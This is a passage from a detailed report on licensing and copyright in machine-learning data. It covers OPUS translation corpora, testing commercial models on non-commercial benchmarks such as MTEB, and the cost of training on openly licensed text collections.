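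WikiMatrix consists of sentences from Wikipedia. Its OPUS page doesn't mention a licence, but the text is under CC BY-SA, and a Danish government catalogue lists WikiMatrix under that licence.

### How much of OPUS remains under three policies

A company could accept every corpus with a stated licence, accept only corpora whose source text is licensed or public, or exclude film subtitles and web-crawled text. The table sorts the front page's figures by policy. "Uncertain" means that the terms are unclear or that the corpora need checking one by one.

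| Group | Share | Any stated licence | Source text licensed or public | No subtitles or crawled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles, CCMatrix | 43.09% | No | No | No |
| NLLB | 22.10% | Yes | No | No |
| ParaCrawl, MultiParaCrawl, HPLT, GoURMET | 9.40% | Yes | No | No |
| CCAligned, MultiCCAligned | 5.39% | Uncertain | No | No |
| MultiHPLT | 2.59% | Uncertain | No | No |
| EU and UN documents | 3.35% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
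| Wikipedia and other Wikimedia text | 2.51% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SETIMES, Tatoeba | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GNOME, KDE4, Mozilla | 1.95% | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |
| XLEnt and small crawled or film corpora | 1.59% | Uncertain | No | No |
| Other corpora on the front page | 1.48% | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Corpora the front page doesn't list | 6.50% | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

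The EU and UN group consists of DGT, UNPC, EUbookshop, EMEA, MultiUN, Europarl, JRC-Acquis, ECB and ELITR-ECA. EUbookshop has the least certain reuse rights of these, because EU publications can include material by outsiders. The crawled corpus GoURMET is under CC0. OPUS lists SETIMES, a set of Balkan news articles, as public domain.

The sums are:

- Any stated licence: 22.10 + 9.40 + 3.35 + 2.51 + 0.05 = 37.41%, or about 38 billion pairs. The uncertain groups add up to 19.50%, so the highest possible figure is 56.91%.
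- Source text licensed or public: 3.35 + 2.51 + 0.05 = 5.91%, or about 6 billion pairs. The uncertain groups add up to 9.93%, for a maximum of 15.84%.
- No subtitles or crawled text: 3.35 + 2.51 + 0.05 + 1.95 = 7.86%, or about 8 billion pairs. The uncertain groups add up to 7.98%, which gives the same maximum of 15.84%.

Accepting any stated licence keeps more data than the other licence rules, but it is hard to defend, because 31.50 points of the 37.41% it keeps depend on packaging licences alone. A company that thinks it needs permission to use the sentences doesn't have it for that part. If a company relies instead on the EU mining exceptions or fair use, it doesn't need a packaging licence to train, so it has no reason to accept ParaCrawl and reject CCMatrix. It would do better to check for rights reservations and lawful access, and to leave out the subtitles. Removing only the subtitles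 would keep about 73% of OPUS.

A rule that excludes subtitles and crawled text is easy to apply, but it filters by genre rather than licence. It still admits the TED talks and the small News Commentary corpus, whose publisher requires written permission. A company that needs a licence for its text has to check the source of each corpus, and will probably be left with between 6% and 9% of OPUS.

Leaving out crawled text would affect some languages more than others. EU documents exist in the EU's official languages and UN documents in six, so an English–French system would still have plenty of text. But almost all the Balinese data in OPUS may be crawled.

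OPUS's tools don't help much with sorting corpora by licence. In an example printed by Tiedemann and colleagues, the search service returns thirteen fields for a corpus, including its size, version and download address, but no licence. Developers can filter by corpus name, but they need their own list of accepted corpora. They should also be wary of the training sets for the Tatoeba translation challenge, because the maintainers merged, deduplicated and shuffled data from across OPUS, which would make it difficult to remove a single corpus.

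The file format affects how easily users can credit sources or check whether a website has reserved its rights. OPUS's native XML files keep the texts whole and store the links between sentences separately. For NLLB, they also include source information and web addresses, according to the corpus's OPUS page. The plain-text files that most people use for training usually leave this information out.

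### How the maintainers license their own models

Tiedemann's group trains translation models on OPUS and had released more than 2,300 of them, under the name OPUS-MT, by 2023. Its training scripts fetch all the OPUS data available for the chosen languages, set some aside for testing, and remove broken characters and sentences of unsuitable length. Tiedemann and colleagues describe no step that checks licences, so a model for two well-covered languages will normally have learned from subtitles and crawled pages.

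The models are nevertheless free for commercial use. The project's description, repeated in *Tools and resources for open translation services*, gives the licence as CC BY 4.0, but some copies on Hugging Face are labelled Apache-2.0. Neither licence can cover a protected sentence that a model has memorised.

The university can rely on Article 3 of the EU directive for the training itself, although its lawful access to the subtitles is again doubtful.

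### What others have made from OPUS

People who reuse OPUS text choose very different licences. Creutz (2018) built Opusparcus, a set of paraphrases in six languages, from the OPUS subtitles. It is licensed under CC BY-NC 4.0, for non-commercial use only. Students and staff scored about 20,000 pairs by hand, and a program ranked the millions of pairs in the training sets.

One university has released text from a single subtitle website as a corpus with no licence, a test set under ODC-By, paraphrases under CC BY-NC and, indirectly, translation models under CC BY. These choices don't change who owns the dialogue. The NC condition on Opusparcus can protect the annotators' scores and perhaps the selection of pairs, but a company that wants to use the subtitles commercially has to deal with the same film owners whether or not the condition applies.

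The volunteers behind LibreTranslate, a free translation program, took 15 million English sentences from ParaCrawl and translated them with Meta's NLLB model, which has a non-commercial licence. In LibreTranslate's *NLLU Datasets* (2023), they put the translations and the packaging under CC BY 4.0 and state that they don't own the source text. The disclaimer is accurate, but the licence on the translations overstates what they can grant, because the owner of a protected English sentence also has rights over its Italian translation.

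A company can also give access to the text without distributing the files. Sketch Engine's *OpenSubtitles* offers the OPUS subtitles inside its search tool, where linguists look up how people translate a phrase. Showing single lines in a search result is easier to defend as quotation or fair use than distributing the corpus.

### Should such models be free for commercial use?

Tiedemann and colleagues argue that permissive licences keep machine translation from becoming the property of a few large companies. Free online services may exploit what their users type, whereas people can run OPUS-MT on their own computers. The project's OPUS-CAT tool adds the models to the software that professional translators use, so confidential documents stay on the translator's machine. A non-commercial licence would prevent this use, because professional translators work for pay.

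The models' design also supports releasing them. They translate one sentence at a time, so they are poorly suited to reproducing a film script or an article. Their output also depends mostly on the sentence the user supplies, unlike a chatbot's answer to a question about a song. The GEMA ruling on memorised lyrics is therefore less of a legal risk for them, although it could still apply if a model had memorised a well-known translation of a famous line. OpenSubtitles makes such memorisation more likely because it contains many versions of the same dialogue.

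One argument against releasing the models is that they may harm the people who wrote the translations. TED's translators are volunteers who contribute under a non-commercial licence, and professional subtitlers earn their living from work that a free model can partly replace. A court that accepted the market dilution argument from *Kadrey* might count this replacement as harm. Releasing the models also lets companies use what universities trained, a practice Andy Baio criticised.

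A non-commercial licence on the models would still be a poor remedy. It would protect writers who never asked for protection, such as the EU's translators, and would not affect the largest translation companies, which train their own models. Releasing a second series of models trained without subtitles or text under non-commercial licences would address the complaint more directly, though quality would fall in some languages.

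The released OPUS-MT weights are safer for a company to use than the training scripts, for the same reasons as with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The scripts are also free to use, but running them downloads every corpus OPUS has for the chosen languages, including subtitles, and the company needs its own legal basis for using each one.

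## Testing a commercial model on a restricted benchmark

Opusparcus, Creutz's set of paraphrases built from the OPUS subtitles, is under CC BY-NC 4.0. It is also a test in MTEB's multilingual benchmark, which companies use to compare the models they sell. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Gemini Embedding 2* that Google's embedding model scored 97.11 on Opusparcus. The model also scored 89.00 on DiaBla, a set of English–French dialogues under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, and 99.09 on BUCC.v2, which has no licence. They recommend the model for search and recommendation systems, so these tests were used for a commercial product.

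### Training, tuning, testing and advertising

Many benchmarks have a training split for training a model, a validation split for comparing versions of it, and a test split for measuring the finished model. Some developers then advertise the score, which involves no further copying of the data. The table shows what a company may do for a product if no copyright exception covers its copying. The last column uses the terms of RACE, a reading test from Carnegie Mellon University, as *Queryable LoRA* (2026) reports them. These terms allow only non-commercial research and forbid commercial exploitation of the passages "or derived data".

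| Act | CC BY-NC 4.0 | RACE's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the training split | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Choose settings on the validation split | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Measure a finished model on the test split | Probably not allowed | Not allowed |
| Advertise the score | Allowed | Disputed |

An experiment by Shanbhogue and colleagues shows how much a company can raise a model's benchmark score by using the benchmark's training split. They trained Gemini Embedding 2 for only a few thousand more steps on the training data of two video-search benchmarks, MSR-VTT and Vatex. Its score rose from 68.2 to 76.1 on MSR-VTT and from 69.2 to 79.5 on Vatex. On YouCook2, a similar benchmark whose data they did not add, its score fell from 55.9 to 55.3. The released model had not been trained on any of these splits.

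Validation is harder to classify than training or testing. In *Validation Dataset*, a post on the forum of the translation toolkit OpenNMT, Yasmin assumes that a company may test a commercial system on non-commercial data but not train on it, and asks about validation. As Yasmin points out, the software does not update the model from the validation sentences, but developers use the validation score to decide when to stop training and which saved version to keep.

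Choosing the best of k versions of a model passes at most log₂ k bits of information about the data into the model. For 1,024 versions that is 10 bits, roughly enough to spell two letters and too little to reproduce a sentence. But the NC condition depends on why the company copied the sentences, and it copied them to get a better product. Another forum user replied that the licensor of such a dataset probably wants to keep it out of every part of a commercial process, though they called the issue a grey area.

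A score is a fact, so the owner of a test cannot use copyright to stop a company from publishing one. An advertisement that quotes the score may still be evidence that the company ran the test for commercial advantage. Research-only terms could also restrict publishing the score if they bind the company as a contract. In an unofficial set of licence questions on Hugging Face, which has no legal standing, quoting a top score in paid marketing counts as a breach of a "research evaluation only" term. RACE's ban on exploiting "derived data" might support a similarly strict reading, though the phrase more naturally means text or labels made from the passages.

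### Does a test need permission?

The usual argument for allowing such testing is that it leaves none of the benchmark's text in the model. The program reads each sentence, compares the model's output with the answers and discards everything, leaving the model unchanged. On this argument, the model can't be a copy or adaptation of the test data, so share-alike terms don't extend to it. Customers who buy the model also receive nothing that belongs to the benchmark's makers.

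This is correct, but it settles only the status of the model. The company still has to copy the sentences, and the NC condition covers even private copies unless an exception applies. If the company ran the test to decide which model to sell, or to persuade buyers, its main purpose was commercial. The licence has no exception for evaluation, unlike the Montreal Data License, which has a separate benchmarking right. On the wording alone, the stricter argument seems right.

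A company that tests on NC data therefore needs a copyright exception, which it can claim more easily because testing leaves none of the text in the model. In the United States, the maker of a free benchmark would struggle to show that an internal test had harmed its market. The purpose of the test also matters. Screenwriters wrote the film dialogue in Opusparcus for audiences, so measuring software with it is a new purpose. DiaBla's makers created their dialogues to evaluate translation systems, so a company that uses them for that has the same purpose and would have a weaker fair use defence, especially if the makers sold commercial licences.

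The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU copyright directive fits testing fairly well. The Hamburg appeal court held that comparing an image with its description was itself mining, and a translation-matching test similarly compares a sentence with its possible translations. That case is now before Germany's highest civil court, which may reject this reasoning. The article's other conditions, such as lawful access, still apply. A company that tests in the UK is in the weakest position, because the UK exception for computational analysis covers only non-commercial research.

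### What practitioners do

Many developers, like Yasmin, treat training on restricted data differently from testing on it. An entrant asked DrivenData, which runs machine-learning competitions, about Distil-Whisper, a speech recogniser trained partly on TED talks under a non-commercial, no-derivatives licence. According to DrivenData's *Whisper Licensing Terms*, the licences on external data and pre-trained models must allow the organisers to release the resulting model for broad use. A rule like this excludes models for their training data, not for the benchmarks used to test them.

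Researchers often describe their use of restricted benchmarks as "research evaluation". *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, lists the licences of the benchmarks it draws on, including CC BY-NC 4.0, and gives research evaluation as the permitted use. *Queryable LoRA* takes two further precautions with RACE, reporting only aggregate scores and reproducing no passages. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) warns in its licence table that "Not stated" does not mean unrestricted.

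The phrase accurately describes what a university is doing. A company that copies it into a product announcement would have to show that research was the main purpose. Google's published scores show that a large company is willing to test a commercial model on NC-licensed and unlicensed data, but not that the data's makers agreed. No court seems to have ruled on a case where a company only tested a model.

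### MTEB's 31 translation-matching tasks

MTEB's documentation lists 31 tasks in which a model must match texts that belong together, mostly translations. The table applies two company policies to the licence labels in the April 2026 version of MTEB's *Semantic Similarity*. The totals for these labels are the same as in the January 2026 version of the list.

Under the strict policy, the company uses a dataset only if its stated licence allows that use commercially. It also follows Creative Commons' cautious advice on share-alike and doesn't train on BY-SA text, because it wants to release its model under another licence. Under the looser policy, it relies on copyright exceptions for tests but still requires a licence for training, and it treats the model's weights as not covered by share-alike terms.

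| Stated terms | Tasks | Test, strict | Test, looser | Republish, either | Train, strict | Train, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Open public-sector terms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CC BY-SA | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Non-commercial condition | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No licence stated | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 17 | 31 | 17 | 9 | 17 |

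The four non-commercial (NC) tasks are DiaBla, IWSLT2017 (translated talks), VieMedEV (Vietnamese–English medical text) and PubChemSMILES (chemical data). Copyright does not protect facts such as a molecule's formula, so the NC label on PubChemSMILES may restrict less than the labels on the other three, unless a database right applies.

The permissive counts depend on MTEB's labels, some of which appear to refer to packaging licences. Two of the CC BY tasks come from question-and-answer pages on the web, and a third, PHINC, comes from social media. Among the BY-SA tasks, NollySenti consists of film reviews and NTREX of translated news. If the original writers never agreed to these licences, the strict company could test on only 12 tasks and train on 6.

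MTEB's multilingual benchmark, the one most companies quote, includes 13 of the 31 tasks. Four are under CC BY, seven under CC BY-SA, one (DiaBla) under an NC licence and one (BUCC.v2) under no stated licence. MTEB's developers explain in a 2025 paper that they started from 550 tasks and removed machine-translated datasets, very specialised ones and those with under-specified licences. That left 343, which they cut to about 130. The filter wasn't meant to exclude NC licences, so DiaBla could stay, but it should have excluded BUCC.v2. Perhaps somebody restored BUCC.v2 during the manual review, when the team replaced some tasks.

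A strict company would skip both tasks. Gemini Embedding 2 averages 85.4 over all 13 tasks and 83.8 over the remaining 11. The 11-task average isn't comparable with other companies' published averages, but MTEB also publishes results for each task, so the company can recalculate its rivals' averages over the same 11 without copying the datasets.

Some evidence suggests that a strict selection by licence still gives a useful test. *DARE-bench* (2026), a data science benchmark, has a subset that leaves out data with share-alike, non-commercial, unknown or custom restrictive terms. Results on this subset were largely consistent with those on the full benchmark. However, this is one benchmark in one field, and in translation matching a strict rule could remove most of the data for a small language.

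A company that publishes its model's weights can also leave the restricted tests to independent researchers, who may run them for their own purposes. The company then copies nothing. This does not work if the company hires the researchers, because under the reasoning in *Great Minds* the company's purpose would count instead of theirs.

### What an aggregate's own licence covers

MTEB's software is open source, so a company may run and modify it, even commercially. But the program downloads each dataset from Hugging Face when needed, and the software licence gives no permission to copy those files. An aggregate's own licence can cover its code, its task descriptions and perhaps its selection of tasks, though MTEB's selection was partly made by formula. The team repeatedly removed the task whose scores were easiest to predict from those of the other tasks, then reviewed the rest by hand.

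Hosting the data needs separate permission. According to MTEB's January 2026 list, its Hugging Face account held 14 of the 31 datasets. By April it held 19, after five moved there from contributors' accounts. The licence labels stayed the same. MTEB can share the NC datasets non-commercially, but BUCC has no licence that would let MTEB share the News Commentary sentences. A company that published a mirror of the whole collection would lack permission for all ten unlicensed datasets, and for the four NC ones if the mirror served its business.

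A single licence label can be wrong for a benchmark made up of several datasets. An earlier version of the Hugging Face card for GLUE, a set of nine English language tests, gave the licence as CC BY 4.0. albertvillanova, in *Fix metadata in dataset card*, changed this to "other" and referred users to the original licence of each dataset. According to the licence table in *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), only one of the nine tasks, WNLI, is under CC BY 4.0. Three others (MNLI, QNLI and STS-B) are wholly or partly share-alike, two have other terms, and the table lists no licence for CoLA, RTE and SST-2. CoLA's makers claim that fair use covers their data, but that defence doesn't license anyone else to use it.

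*SuperGLUE* (2019), a harder successor, accepted only tasks whose licences allowed use and redistribution for research. That was enough for the universities that took part, but it gives a company no assurance about commercial use. *KLUE* (2021), a Korean benchmark, was designed from the outset to allow commercial use and redistribution, partly because company laboratories were doing so much research. Choosing sources to fit that aim is much easier than clearing the rights afterwards.

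Some newer benchmarks list separate licence terms for each component. Learning Commons' *Licenses* puts an evaluation package's code under MIT, its prompts under CC BY 4.0 and its annotated corpus under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) puts its own code and annotations under MIT and leaves third-party datasets under their original terms. A company can use the MIT-licensed parts of either package and decide separately about the rest.

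*ComplexIF* is a more complicated case because its makers used the NC benchmark as a source of "rubric seeds", the starting points for new marking criteria. If the new criteria repeat protected wording, the makers have to publish that part under non-commercial terms, whatever label they put on the whole. AI models also wrote some of the test material, and the model providers' terms apply to it.

If an aggregator licenses material without the owner's permission, the owner can still claim it. MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, was a standard test of mathematical ability for years. In January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches mathematics online, sent Hugging Face a takedown notice complaining that the whole set had apparently been copied from its learning platform, Alcumus. Access is now disabled, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics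 Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset*. Companies can still quote their old MATH scores, but they can't download the test from that page to measure a new model.

### Translated and reformatted tests

A no-derivatives licence hardly affects a private test, since version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences allows private adaptations. But a company can't publish a test that it has translated, so outsiders can't check the result. People can probably share IWSLT2017, which is under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, as sentence pairs as long as they don't rewrite the sentences.

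Anyone who publishes a translated benchmark needs permission from the owner of the original, and MTEB's labels often don't show whether the publisher got it. SAMSumFa is a machine translation into Persian of SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues with summaries. Samsung released the English original under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, which forbids sharing translations. MTEB lists no licence for SAMSumFa, so a company could mistake this for an ordinary gap in the metadata and miss the restriction.

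MTEB states no licence for the English version of BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentence pairs, but the Vietnamese translation is labelled CC BY-SA 4.0. Pham, Luu and colleagues (2026) made the translation for *VN-MTEB*, a benchmark built by translating existing datasets. One AI model translated the sentences, others removed poor translations, and a language model scored the rest. As with LibreTranslate's translations from ParaCrawl, the label can't grant rights that belong to the people who wrote the English sentences.

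*TabiBERT* (2025) is more careful with its Turkish benchmark. The team translated six English datasets with GPT-4.1 and redistributes them under the terms of their sources, where the sources state any. It also withdrew its translation of MedNLI, a medical dataset, because it lacked the necessary access to the original. Redistributing a translation under its source's terms works for BY and BY-SA sources, and for NC sources if the sharing is non-commercial, but not for ND sources or sources without any terms.

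A benchmark maker can use restricted text without redistributing it. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven benchmarks for testing content moderation, including BeaverTails, which is under CC BY-NC 4.0. It publishes only item numbers, simplified labels and the tested models' outputs, and users fetch the text from the original benchmarks. For text under a no-derivatives (ND) licence, a benchmark maker can publish a translation script instead of a translation. Neither method gives a company permission to copy BeaverTails, so a company using it still has to decide whether its test falls under the non-commercial (NC) condition.

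### Benchmarks that forbid training

Some benchmark makers welcome commercial testing but don't want anyone to train on their questions, because a model that has seen the questions gets an inflated score. The MTEB team left MS MARCO out of the newer version of its English benchmark for this reason. The all-MiniLM models did worse on that version, probably because they had trained on MS MARCO. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which introduces a small Google model, excludes from its comparison any model trained on more than a quarter of MTEB's data.

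The weakest way to forbid training on a benchmark is to release it under a permissive licence and ask users not to train on it. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, is under the MIT licence and explicitly invites companies to use it for evaluation. It also states that its data "should not be used as training data" and discourages misleading competitive claims. MIT allows almost any use, so a company that trained on the scenarios could point to the licence. A court might read the request as a contract term if the company had clearly accepted it, but the word "should" makes that unlikely.

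A custom licence that permits only evaluation is stronger than a non-commercial (NC) label. Copies made for training would fall outside the permission, so the company would need a copyright exception. In the EU, a notice that names training is much more likely than an NC label to count as a reservation of rights, provided that machines can read it and its author owns the text. In the United States, the fourth fair use factor includes the effect on the work's value, and a benchmark's owner could argue that a test is worth little once models have memorised it. This argument may fail, because courts mostly count harm from copies that replace the original.

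Even a valid ban is hard to police, because an embedding model can't reproduce the questions it was trained on and few companies list their training data in full. *QuArch* (2025), a test about computer architecture, therefore uses several defences. It controls who gets access and stores the answers in encrypted files. Users must agree that if they use another AI model to mark the answers, it will either run locally or come from a provider that guarantees not to train on what it receives. The agreement binds only the people who accepted it, so a company that found a leaked copy elsewhere could ignore it. *QuArch* also keeps some questions private, and a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones.

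The most reliable protection is to withhold the questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) describes a planned server for DGEval, a test on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. The server will return scores without showing the questions or answers, and users will have to sign a licence agreement. Access gives no rights in the Code, which the International Maritime Organization publishes, so a company that wants its model to consult the Code while answering needs a separate licence. Outsiders also can't check the questions for mistakes and have to trust the marking.

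## Replacing restricted data with openly licensed text

If a corpus's terms forbid commercial training or can't be established, a developer can train on other text instead, but finding enough is difficult. Only 6% to 9% of OPUS met a rule that required a licence for the source text, and general language models need far more text than translation models do. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of recent large models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

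In 2025 several teams published large collections of openly licensed text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but they disagreed about what counts as open enough.

### Four collections and their rules

| Collection | Share-alike text | Web pages with a Creative Commons mark | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | No | No | 1.35 trillion |
| Common Corpus | Yes | No | 2 trillion |
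| Common Pile | Yes | From 537 websites checked by hand | About 460 billion after cleaning |
| MixtureVitae | Yes | Yes, found by keyword | 211 billion |

*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) sets the strictest rule, with three tests applied in order. Text passes if it was never under copyright, like US federal documents, or if it has since entered the public domain. Otherwise its licence must allow commercial use and derivative works, impose neither a share-alike duty nor a ban on machine learning, and require only credit that a developer can realistically give. CC BY text passes only where one credit covers a whole source, such as the EU's official journal.

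Sixteen sources passed Bommarito and colleagues' screening for the strictest collection, nearly all of them legal or governmental. Company filings with the US securities regulator supply 72% of the tokens. Companies write these filings and can own copyright in them, and Bommarito and colleagues rely on disclosure law and the filing system's terms instead of a standard licence. This makes the right to use the filings more debatable than for most of the other sources.

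In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accepted any licence that lets everyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. This admits CC BY, CC BY-SA and permissive software licences and excludes non-commercial (NC) and no-derivatives (ND) licences. They also left out text written by language models, and sources where they doubted that the rights holder had chosen the licence. For example, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand because many uploaders put a CC BY label on other people's work.

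The 30 sources came to 7.6 terabytes, nearly two-thirds of it computer code. Removing duplicates, poor code, scanning errors and text in other languages left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens, estimated from the ratio of tokens to text size in the training table.

Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, is larger and covers many languages. Most of it is in the public domain. Langlais and colleagues found scientific papers through OpenAlex, a catalogue that records licences, and checked authors' dates where they could not rely on a library's statement that a book was out of copyright. Kandpal and colleagues object that OpenAlex's licence data is often wrong and that some sources lack a licence record for each document. Langlais and colleagues partly address these objections by recording a licence and source address for the vast majority of the corpus, but licences copied from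 OpenAlex may still be wrong.

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) has the loosest rule for including text. It combines licensed text with government websites, web pages that mention an open licence, and a large amount of text written by AI models. The paper justifies including the government pages partly by fair use, so the collection still relies in part on the exceptions that a licence filter is supposed to make unnecessary.

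### What the filter costs

Kandpal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections, so that only the data differed. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers. MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, and in HellaSwag the model must choose the most likely ending to a description of an everyday scene.

| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Reported average |
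|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 26.3 | 29.9 | 36.2 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| Common Pile | 29.5 | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| The Pile (mixed and unlicensed) | 27.8 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | 27.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb (carefully filtered web text) | 29.1 | 48.2 | 43.7 |

A simple mean of the seven tests is one to two points lower than each reported average, but the models rank in the same order. The model trained on the Common Pile scored about as well as the one trained on ordinary web text and roughly three points below the best. No model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so HellaSwag shows the differences between models more clearly. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that models do better on HellaSwag when trained on text about hobbies, sports and personal life, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. People rarely put an open licence on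 that kind of writing.

The team then trained two larger models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. One saw 1 trillion tokens and the other 2 trillion. They compared these with models of the same size and training length that had learned from unlicensed text. Their averages mix nine language tests with two coding tests, and separating the two changes the picture:

| Model | Tokens | Nine language tests | Two coding tests | All eleven |
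|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 58.9 | 36.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 59.9 | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 59.8 | 30.8 | 54.5 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 60.6 | 42.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 62.1 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 62.2 | 43.5 | 58.8 |

Comma's lead over the two Llama models comes from code, which is plentiful under open licences. On language tests it trails them by an average of 1 to 1.5 points, with the largest gap again on HellaSwag (62.6 against 76.2 for Llama 1). The average gap is small, but the rival models date from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 across all eleven tests.

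The shortage of text is the more serious limit. The team repeated its better sources up to six times to reach 1 trillion tokens, and ran the whole mixture twice to reach 2 trillion, with up to 16 passes over some sources. It expects diminishing returns from this repetition. Langlais and colleagues describe their collection, the largest of the four, as big enough only for small models.

Results from their own models support that. One with 1.2 billion parameters scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, about the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B (79.9%). On two tests of choosing the better of two continuations, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, compared with 59.4% and 59.3% for Gemma. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had learned grammar but very little about how ordinary events unfold.

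*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a Common Pile model smaller than Comma, with 1.8 billion parameters and a main training stage of 156 billion tokens. It beat other open models of its size on standard language tests, and only Comma 7B and models trained on riskier data did better. Openly licensed English text may therefore be enough for a small model.

### How the admission rule changes the result

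Excluding share-alike text removes Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. They make up only 8% of the Common Pile after cleaning, but Kandpal's team valued them enough to repeat them until they supplied 22% of Comma's training tokens. KL3M, which excludes both, came last in the 28-billion-token experiment. That experiment does not isolate the effect of excluding share-alike text, because KL3M also has far more legal prose than the other collections.

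Bommarito and colleagues exclude this text because they think BY-SA would force a model trained on it to carry the same licence. They also asked the Wikimedia Foundation what compliance requires, and it replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough. The Foundation's view isn't binding, and a company that thinks share-alike doesn't extend to its model can use Wikipedia and benefit greatly. A company that wants to avoid any dispute over its model's licence has a reason to exclude the text, as KL3M does, but the model's quality will suffer.

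A Creative Commons mark on a web page may apply only to a single photograph. Kandpal's team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for such marks and then inspected the 1,000 websites that contributed the most text. Only 537 applied the licence to all their text, and those sites supplied 3% of the cleaned Common Pile. Langlais and colleagues left marked web pages out of their corpus for the same reason, though they hope to add them once they can check the marks better.

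MixtureVitae keeps pages that mention a licence such as CC BY-SA, unless they also contain a phrase like "all rights reserved". Judging by those 1,000 websites, this filter probably keeps many pages whose owners licensed only a picture.

The looser rule produced better models. Nguyen and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each collection. The MixtureVitae model clearly beat those trained on the Common Pile and Common Corpus. It also overtook the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection of web pages, and came close to the one trained on DCLM, another filtered web collection. The model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, also web text, still performed better than the MixtureVitae model.

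It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the licensing rule, because MixtureVitae also contains many worked maths problems and sample instructions. Some of these additions may break the dataset's own rules. The team accepts synthetic text only from models under permissive licences, but its sources include UltraFeedback, which LG's tracing agent found was made partly with GPT-4.

### Search models without MS MARCO

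Embedding models need much less data, so a company can more easily do without one restricted dataset. IBM left out MS MARCO, which Microsoft offers for research only, when building the models in *Granite Embedding Models* (2025). It used other question-and-answer datasets, pairs of titles and texts from the web, and questions written by AI models.

The table gives search scores on 15 English datasets, including MS MARCO. A higher score means relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The three models have similar designs.

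| Model | Trained on MS MARCO | MS MARCO test | Average of 15 | Average without MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 125M | No | 32.5 | 52.3 | 53.7 |
| E5 base | Yes | 41.8 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| BGE base | Yes | 41.4 | 53.3 | 54.1 |

Granite, trained without MS MARCO, lost about nine points on that dataset, but on the other 14 it beat E5 and finished 0.4 points behind BGE. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) reports that a successor, also trained without MS MARCO, raised IBM's average on MTEB's newer English search tests from 55.7 to 56.4.

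The gap was much larger in Chinese, where IBM's multilingual model scored 45.2 and the multilingual E5 scored 61.6. IBM attributes this to two Chinese datasets that its rivals trained on and it did not. IBM doesn't say it left them out because of their licences, but the result shows how much one or two good datasets can matter in a language.

IBM reports using only permissively licensed public datasets for Granite, but one training step used BookCorpus, which the Queen's University audit listed without a licence. The English 125M model also learned from a Mistral model, whose training data IBM did not choose.

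### Too little text, too old, and sometimes mislabelled

KL3M and the Common Pile are almost entirely in English. Common Corpus has at least 10 billion tokens each for only nine languages. *The German Commons* (2025) describes the largest collection of open German text, at 154.56 billion tokens. That is enough to train a small model but far less than the trillions of tokens used for current models, even though the collection includes share-alike text.

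The situation is worse for Danish. The largest parts of the collection in *Dynaword* (2025) include 532 million tokens of scanned books and 389 million from a debate forum. Training on the collection still improved small models on seven of nine tasks.

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a Norwegian experiment that compared 7-billion-parameter models trained with and without publishers' books and newspapers, used with the rights holders' consent. Adding both books and newspapers tended to improve results on 28 Norwegian tasks, but adding fiction alone seemed to make them worse. The models trained without them were still trained on crawled web pages, so a model limited to openly licensed Norwegian text would probably gain more from the publishers' material.

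Much open text is free to use only because it is old enough to be out of copyright. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces a Polish corpus of 3.1 billion words from before 1918, with a record of where each document came from and a rights review for each source. Models trained on it are better suited to historical research than to everyday tasks such as writing emails. Old books and newspapers also contain prejudices that few developers want a model to repeat, so Langlais's team built a filter for them, along with tools to detect and repair scanning errors. Users may still have to clean the text. *Under the Influence* (2026) removed documents from Common Corpus in which fewer than 85% of the characters were letters or digits, or belonged to the target language.

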